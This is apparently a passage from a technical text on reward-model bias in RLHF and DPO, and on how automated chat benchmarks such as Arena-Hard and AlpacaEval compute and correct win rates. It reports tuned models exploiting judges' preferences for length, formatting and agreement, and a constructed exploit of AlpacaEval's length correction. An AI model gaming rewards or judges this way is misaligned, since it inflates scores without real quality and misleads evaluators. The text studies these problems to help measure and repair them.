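$$\text{best-of-}n: \; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}: \; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how quickly errors offset that improvement. Both differ between the two methods. Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. Because the gold judge was itself a model, these curves don't show any errors it shared with the models trained on its labels. However, *AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 experiment cited in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that human preference also dropped once the reward passed a certain level.

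DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. Park and colleagues tested this by training a model of 2.8 billion parameters for two passes through the dialogue data from Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 judged how often the model's answers beat the ones the crowdworkers had preferred. This win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, when the answers were already almost twice as long as before tuning. After that, the length and the KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate did not.

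A second run, with a penalty on length, improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the first. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of the first run's. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. This evidence comes from two runs on one dataset, but it is hard to explain if the extra length made the answers better.

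### A reward for length alone

In that dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only about 5%, yet DPO produced answers twice as long as either. This happened partly because the policy moved away from the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers.

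Singhal and colleagues studied the same problem in PPO, asking how much of its apparent success came from length. They used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and three sets of preference pairs. *WebGPT* has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. *Stack* has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. *RLCD* has 40,000 synthetic pairs, made by prompting a model for good replies and for bad ones, for instance by telling it to be unhelpful.

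To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few answers from before and after tuning were of similar length. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap in length, and its share was 15%.

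Then they removed the reward model altogether. They set a target length $L$ for each dataset, between 120 and 250 tokens, and ran PPO with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest at the target and knows nothing about the content. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the untuned model and took the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared each version with the untuned model on 500 prompts per dataset.

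| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, untuned | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length-only PPO did about as well as standard PPO on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues also compared the two directly in the first version of their paper, and length-only PPO won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD and 43% on Stack. This means the learned reward helped somewhat on Stack's technical questions but very little on the other two datasets.

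A judge's preference for long answers can't explain all of these results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while length-only PPO won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, length-only PPO's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and so leads the policy to write more descriptive answers. If they are right, rewarding length alone can produce some real improvement.

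The bias toward longer answers began in the reward models. Always picking the longer answer would match the labels 56% to 63% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward was much stronger, at 0.55 to 0.72. The researchers found the reason by tracking individual pairs through training. The reward models made little progress on most pairs. Those they learned confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where it had lost. The researchers caution that their results, from a 7-billion-parameter model and open data, may not apply to large commercial systems with better preference data.

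### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Other features of style can spread in the same way as length. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The gap for bold text was much larger in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, at 42.8% against 16.8%. GPT-4 also chose answers with emojis and links more often, but in the Arena votes winners and losers differed on each by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists both among the biases of human evaluators.

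These counts don't show that formatting caused anyone's choice, because better models may also format more. To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers for each feature, matching an answer that had the feature with a copy that didn't. An unbiased judge should pick the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87% for links and for emojis, and 76% for lists. FsfairX, a popular open reward model, favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs, lists in 68.5% and links in 64.5%, but emojis in only 15%. People did not take this test. Some preference for lists and links is reasonable, since removing a list's numbering or a link can make an answer less useful, but a preference for bold text is harder to justify this way.

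The researchers next measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold text to 88%. Even 0.14% raised the figure for lists to 71.5%.

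Such a small number of pairs could have this effect partly because the two answers in each pair differed in only one way, and nothing left in the data contradicted the pattern. Real preference data is messier, but it also contains far more formatted answers.

Zhang and colleagues tuned chat models with the biased reward models. Every version used more bold text and lists than before, even the one tuned with the cleaned reward model. Online DPO and PPO increased the formatting more than DPO on a fixed set of pairs, with the same number of queries to the reward model. In each round of the online methods, the policy produces slightly more formatted answers, the reward model scores the most formatted ones highest, and the next round builds on the result. Adding a heading is also much easier to learn than getting a legal deadline right. Any feature that a reward model overvalues can increase in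 this way, including agreement with the user.

### Repairs and what they cost

An obvious remedy is a higher β. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues tripled it and got answers of 120 tokens instead of 230, but the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training made no progress on two of the three datasets.

They also balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the untuned model's and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores remained almost as strongly correlated with length as before, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the only cause of the correlation.

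*ODIN* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the reward model, giving it two outputs, one for quality and one for length. It is trained so that their sum predicts the raters' choices. An extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and makes the length score follow length closely. The developer then discards the length score and tunes the policy on the quality score alone.

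Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to bold text and lists. Before the change, their reward model picked the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5%. Afterwards it picked them 50.5% and 53% of the time, and its accuracy on RewardBench barely fell. This required skipping the extra term for groups of answers without any formatting, where the correlation is meaningless. An earlier attempt that kept the term for those groups reduced the bias towards bold text but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57% of the training pairs and also made the reward model less accurate.

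For DPO, Park and colleagues subtract a cost of α per token from the reward and repeat the derivation. The result is the ordinary DPO loss with one more term inside the sigmoid:

$$\alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with a gap of 0.5 in its favour. Length has then already explained part of the rater's choice, and the pair changes the policy less. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the pair changes the policy more.

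At similar lengths, the regularised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO. When lengths were not matched, the win rates were slightly higher on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, and neither difference was statistically significant. The method requires a formula for the quality it penalises, which is easy to write for length but much harder for something like a flattering tone.

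A developer who has only a finished reward model can correct its scores afterwards. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the average reward at each length from a large set of scored answers, and subtract it:

$$r_{\text{calibrated}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \hat{r}(|y|)$$

The corrected score shows how much better an answer scores than others of about the same length. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, and the worst result was a loss of about one point.

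The researchers then used DPO to tune two small chat models with two reward models each. Compared with uncorrected scores, calibrated scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 10 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. Some of this gain is expected, because the win rate and the calibration both remove the credit for length. A plain penalty of 0.001 per character achieved most of the gain. Eight other benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, give a more independent check. With one of the reward models, calibration reduced the drop in Gemma's average on these benchmarks but did not prevent it. The average fell from 63.7 before tuning to 55.3 with uncorrected scores and 58.3 with calibrated ones.

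### When the extra length helps

Calibration assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, and there are good reasons to doubt this. The long reply is long because it includes a letter, which the tenant may need. In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues accepted that raters may legitimately prefer longer answers and that answers of the right length are often more informative and useful.

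Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) make this the basis of their method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Somebody who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, they argue, while somebody who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Treating length the same way in both cases removes a real signal along with the bias. Their reward model therefore has separate quality and length scores, like ODIN, but keeps both and adds a third output that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

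$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x, y) + g(x) \, r_{\text{length}}(x, y)$$

They trained this model and three others on WebGPT. They also divided the comparisons into *length-sensitive* and *length-neutral* ones, based on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. After tuning the policies with PPO, they used GPT-4o to judge each one against the policy tuned with the plain reward model.

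| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive | Policy's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | (baseline) |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 28% and 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 37% and 28% |

On length-neutral comparisons, the plain reward model did worse than chance. ODIN and balanced data fixed much of this but led to more than twice as many errors where length mattered. The policy tuned with ODIN wrote answers 21% shorter than the policy tuned with the plain reward model. Against that policy, it won 30% and lost 22% of the time on length-neutral questions, but won 26% and lost 40% on length-sensitive ones.

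Weighting length by the prompt was the only repair here that improved on the plain model's overall accuracy, and it did so by one point. The tuned policy's answers were 13% shorter, and it won more often than it lost on both kinds of question. The error rate on length-sensitive comparisons rose by 11 points, a loss Bu and colleagues call minimal. They also report that some combinations of model and dataset didn't produce needlessly long answers in preliminary experiments, and they don't yet know which combinations do.

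## How an automated chat benchmark produces a win rate

Collecting enough human votes to compare a newly tuned model with its rivals is slow and expensive. Benchmarks with an automated judge are much cheaper. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model on its benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, at about $20.

### One comparison on Arena-Hard-Auto

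The first version of the benchmark has 500 prompts, chosen from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Topics such as game development scored high, while greetings scored low. The researchers then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, so most of the prompts are technical problems.

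Every model answers the same prompts, and the judge compares its answers with those of one baseline, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. In a comparison that Li and colleagues print in full, the models had to write a folk-style melody in a notation that uses letters for notes. GPT-4 wrote a tune in G major, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, wrote one in C major and added a short explanation.

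GPT-4 Turbo judged the two answers, which were labelled only as Assistant A and Assistant B. Its instructions were to write its own answer first, compare both answers with that one and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether each answer was helpful, relevant and concise, and whether anything important was missing. If a prompt was ambiguous, it was supposed to prefer a clarifying question to a guess. In theory, that favours the short reply to the tenant, which asks where the tenant lives.

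For the folk tune, the judge wrote its own melody in D major before reviewing the two answers. It found GPT-4's tune more traditional in structure and GPT-3.5's more basic, and reported no significant mistakes in either. The judge must end with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Here it rated GPT-4's tune slightly better.

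Every bar in both tunes has the wrong number of beats. Both tunes declare four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars contain two and GPT-3.5's contain three. The judge's page of reasoning does not mention the error, though the verdict might have been the same if it had, since both answers share it.

The judge then compares the same two answers in the opposite order, in case it favours an answer because of its position. Two comparisons on each of 500 prompts give 1,000 judgments per model. A significant loss lowers a model's score more than a slight one, so the final score is not simply the share of prompts it won.

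To get that score, the researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline scores 50% by definition, and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%. They estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new set of comparisons at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores. They do this 100 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which ran from 57.9% to 62.9% for Claude 3 Opus. The interval accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for mistakes that the judge makes consistently or the effect of choosing a different baseline.

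### How the other benchmarks differ

MT-Bench is older and smaller. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 usually grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reported that strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

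AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The judge receives each pair of answers in random order and names the better one with a single token. The benchmark records the probability of the token for the evaluated model instead of a plain win or loss, so a close call counts as roughly half a win. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

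The prompts differ too. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort them by type and found more open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval and more coding and mathematics in Arena-Hard. *WildBench* (2024) uses tasks collected from real users' conversations and reviewed by hand. It considers most of AlpacaEval's tasks too simple or superficial.

The table follows a comparison in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package for running these benchmarks with any judge.

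| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with follow-ups | none in the usual form | GPT-4 | a grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | a probability |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | one of five verdicts |

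### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval's designers didn't correct for length at first because, in the data they had studied, people and the automated judge had a similar preference for long answers. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference, probably further than they could have exploited a person's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

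They fit a regression to the judge's preferences. For a model $m$ and baseline $b$ with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$ to an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

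where σ is the same sigmoid as in a reward model's loss. The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices between these two models. The function tanh always stays between −1 and 1, so making an already long answer longer adds very little. The instruction term allows for the fact that some tasks are harder than others for the baseline, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$.

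To get the corrected win rate, the researchers keep the fitted coefficients but set the two lengths equal, which makes the length term zero. They then average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 0.59, the length term is 0.59 × tanh(1), or about 0.45. With a model term of 0.10 and the instruction term ignored, the total is 0.55, and the raw win rate is σ(0.55), or 63%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(0.10), or 52.5%, so most of the model's lead comes from the length of its answers.

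GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so it scores 50% against its own answers. When Dubois and colleagues told it to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, it fell to 22.9%. After a regression to correct for length, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The regression may have missed some of the judge's preference for length, or the concise answers may have left out useful material.

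The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. An earlier GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models tuned with human or artificial preferences lost the most. This kind of training had doubled answer length in Park and colleagues' experiment. Dubois and colleagues considered the losses consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

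Correcting for length created another way to cheat. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length. Adding a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

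Like the calibration of reward scores, the correction can remove credit for useful extra text, such as the letter in the long reply to the tenant.

Arena-Hard has a similar option called style control, which adds length and the density of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Li and colleagues tested it by telling three models to write in different ways. Without style control, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8% and the ordinary version 41.7%. The ordinary version of all three models scored highest after style control, so asking for extra detail or formatting lowered the score.

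### What agreement and separability measure

One of Arena-Hard's two main claims concerns *separability*, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. In a test on 20 models, which form 190 pairs, Arena-Hard separated 166 pairs, or 87.4%. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%.

A benchmark can separate models and still put them in the wrong order, so the second claim concerns agreement with human preference, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the LMSYS post that announced Arena-Hard, defines agreement over the pairs of models that the votes can separate. A benchmark scores +1 for a pair if it ranks the two models in the same order as the votes with confidence, −1 if it reverses them with confidence, and 0 if it can't tell them apart. The average was 89.1% for Arena-Hard, 81.2%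 for AlpacaEval and 26.1% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard's agreement fell to 66.7% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

The later paper by Li and colleagues reports 90.9% agreement, and 98.6% when style control is applied both to the benchmark and to votes on difficult English prompts. It describes agreement as an average over all pairs, with a zero whenever either the benchmark or the votes can't separate the models. Under that definition, agreement could never exceed separability, which was about 87% in both cases. The published figures therefore seem to follow the earlier definition, which leaves out every pair too close for the votes to separate.

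Rank correlation, the other common measure, includes close pairs but gives them very little weight. Imagine a benchmark that ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every one of those ten neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order, yet the *Spearman correlation* with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, is still 0.985. Dubois and colleagues reported that length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This was across 38 models, a list wide enough to include both GPT-4 and much weaker systems. (The improvement was also not quite statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.07.)

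Correlations are much lower when the models are closer in ability. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on 20 mostly strong models, using 100 English prompts from Arena. The rankings from general-purpose judges had Spearman correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking. The uncertainty was large, and one judge's correlation of 0.69 had an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. The researchers attribute the lower correlations to the models being stronger and closer in ability, though using only 100 prompts must also have added noise.

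On individual comparisons, those judges' agreement with voters was not far above chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.17. The researchers did only slightly better, at 0.2, when they annotated 200 prompts themselves.

### Why beating one baseline doesn't show parity

Suppose two models each beat GPT-4-0314 on the same 60 of 100 prompts and lose on the other 40. Both have a win rate of 60%, but one could still have written the better answer to all 100 prompts, because the benchmark compares each model only with GPT-4-0314. A tie on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a small open model is as good as a frontier system.

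A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such preferences on AlpacaEval and showed that the ranking of models depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It proposes a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of baseline affects rankings on Arena-Hard v2.0. It used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for the others. With the open model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rankings agreed with Arena's human ranking on about 74% of pairs of models on average, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 79% with the best baseline and 66% with the worst, OpenAI's o3.

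OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models, which made it a worse baseline than middling models. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts did not help rank the others. However, even the full round-robin agreed with the human ranking on only about 75% of pairs, so a better baseline would not have fixed most of the disagreement. The judge and the voters may have applied different criteria, and they also judged responses to different prompts.

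Arena-Hard v2.0 also has too few prompts, at 750, to reliably detect a small difference between two models. Only some prompts are informative, meaning that the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that if one model wins 55% of the informative prompts, the benchmark needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the best baseline, 61% of prompts were informative, so the benchmark would need 1,012 prompts in total. With o3 as the baseline, it would need 1,372. Taking the strength of each verdict into account reduces the requirement, but only to about 930 for an average baseline.

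Many published gaps are smaller than that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a database of verdicts from the first version, gives each of 72 models an average between 0 and 1. Athene-V2-Chat, Nemotron-70B and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are third, fourth and fifth, at 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714, but gaps this small are almost no evidence that one of the three is better than another.

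Even a clear win shows only that a model beat that baseline on those prompts. Lushtaku and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on both versions of Arena-Hard with the same judge. It scored 81% on the first version and 50% on the second, which has stronger baselines and different prompts. By that judge's ratings, the 50% puts it level with o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025. That is impressive for its size, but those two models were no longer among the most capable by 2026. The first version of Arena-Hard also has no long conversations and no prompts in other languages, so it can't show that two models are equally good at either.

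### What developers report in 2026

Arena-Hard v2.0 still appears in new model reports. It has 500 prompts on software, mathematics and similar problems, and 250 on creative writing. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (July 2026) both use it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Both let the model reason before answering and leave style control off so that readers can compare the scores with other developers' official figures.

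Researchers report Arena-Hard 2.0 results in different ways. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses style control and gives separate results for creative writing and hard prompts. Readers therefore have to check the judge, the style setting and the set of prompts before comparing two "Arena-Hard 2.0" scores.

The older benchmarks are now used mainly in research. *References Improve LLM Alignment* uses AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard to compare training methods, and Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and both versions of Arena-Hard. They used Gemma 4 31B, an open model, as the judge throughout, and warn that their scores aren't comparable with the published leaderboards. They preferred open judges because OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for the multilingual version of Arena-Hard. After that, nobody will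 be able to score new models with the same judge as the old ones.

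## What automated judges favour

Using one judge for every model makes the scores comparable but builds that judge's preferences into the whole ranking. Arena-Hard's instructions list several qualities to consider but give them no weights, so the weights depend on how the judge's developer trained it.

### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure those weights. They rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, in that order, before giving an overall verdict. They also told the judge not to favour longer answers or let one criterion affect another. The answers came from several GPT models, a set of chat models tuned from Llama-3-8B, and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. They used four judges, three from OpenAI and one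 from Anthropic. For each judge, they calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that the judges had reweighted the criteria, favouring style and completeness and almost ignoring some others. The correlations alone are weak support for this, because all the scores came from the same judge. People who like something overall tend to rate it highly on every separate quality, which psychologists call a halo effect, and a language model may do the same. Suppose a judge forms one general impression of an answer, then gives a style score equal to that impression plus random error. Over 500 prompts the errors nearly cancel, so the models' style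 scores match their overall scores almost perfectly, even if style had no influence on the impression. Including OPT-125M probably raised the correlations further, since such a weak model would do badly on almost everything.

The paper's data show signs of a halo effect. In a separate analysis of GPT-4o's scores for individual comparisons, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on a single underlying factor. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness and style scores.

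The instructions also defined good style as varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. The top-scoring model was a Llama-3-8B model tuned on the Magpie dataset and then with DPO. A sample response opens with "What a fantastic idea!", has five headings and many lists, and closes by wishing the user luck. A judge following the definition should have marked this down. But the style ranking was identical to the overall ranking, so the "style" score probably measured something closer to general approval.

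A halo effect can't explain everything, though, because it would have raised the correlation for conciseness too. The judges could apparently tell which answers were concise but gave them little credit for it.

### One wrong fact and a sarcastic tone

The researchers also made four altered versions of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, since the alteration is the only systematic difference between the original answers and each new version. GPT-4o-mini wrote three of the versions, making every answer repetitive in one, as short as possible in another, and sarcastic in the third, without changing the facts. For the fourth, the researchers edited each answer by hand to make one important fact wrong.

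| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Compressed text | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 50 would fall to 43.5 with the wrong facts and to 2 with the sarcasm. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini marks answers down severely for a rude tone and often doesn't mark them down for a single error. It is weaker evidence that tone affects the judge's scores more than accuracy does, because the two changes to the answers differ so much in size.

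Feuer and colleagues print every version of one answer, a reply to a user who wanted help building a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDFs. The wrong version reverses only one bullet point in a long answer, so that it recommends inconsistent formatting. The sarcastic version follows an instruction to "try to annoy the reader" and adds jeers to almost every line. A fairer comparison would put one sarcastic remark against one wrong fact, or a jeering answer against one with errors throughout. It would also have people judge the same versions, since they might reject a mocking answer as firmly as the automated judges do.

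The compressed version keeps nearly all the recommended software but cuts much of the explanation, such as the reason for putting the data in a consistent format, so some of the 63% may be a fair penalty for missing information. The repetitive version reads much like the original, so its small loss doesn't show whether varied vocabulary affects the judge's verdict.

Even with these reservations, 13% is a small deduction for the kind of error that can matter most. The long reply to the tenant contains such an error, one wrong deadline in an otherwise polished answer.

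GPT-4o-mini did not reward every superficial sign of quality. When the researchers added real but often irrelevant references to a model's answers, the model's score fell by about half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. Other researchers, however, have obtained high scores on automated chat benchmarks with output that had no useful content.

### SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to test whether models that a judge rates more highly also improve in other ways. It combines 19 existing tests, with a total of 152,380 questions that have known answers. The tests cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which the researchers use as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

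Researchers tested three chat models, trained with supervised fine-tuning on different datasets, before and after tuning each one with DPO on the same preference data.

| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
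| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score every time and more than doubled it for Tulu and Magpie. World knowledge fell every time, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The changes in instruction following were all smaller than the margin of error, and only Magpie became much safer. (The paper's appendix gives different figures for two of the UltraChat entries, 4.4 on Arena-Hard before DPO and 46.8 on safety after it.)

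After DPO, Magpie scored more than three times as high as Tulu on Arena-Hard but lower on all three parts of SOS-Bench. Someone choosing between them by Arena-Hard score would have picked the model with worse results on knowledge and instruction following.

Fine-tuning showed a similar split. Larger datasets with more varied prompts improved all three parts of SOS-Bench, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern.

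About 85% of SOS-Bench's questions test safety, and only 740 test instruction following, which is itself a narrow measure of helpfulness. None of these tests can show whether an explanation is clear or whether a frightened tenant, for example, could use it. A tuned model could therefore know slightly less and still give better advice, and SOS-Bench would not detect the improvement. The results show that Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench measure different things, but not that everything Arena-Hard measures beyond SOS-Bench is superficial.

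The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. Yet among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the true correlations could range from moderately negative to nearly 0.9.

### Which findings hold for newer judges

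The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are much better at finding errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, some released only weeks earlier. One of their tests was JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. Agreement with those labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, the judge that deducted only 13% for a wrong fact. It was 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 for GPT-5.4, 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the highest-scoring judges would probably have deducted more than 13%.

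Judges that were better at detecting errors agreed with people's preferences little more than other judges did. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-4o.

Norman and colleagues point out that the same MT-Bench judges look far better by raw agreement, at 79% to 85%, and they attribute the gap from kappa to agreement by chance. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with three equally common verdicts would still give a kappa close to 0.8. The raw measure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and kappa apparently doesn't, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

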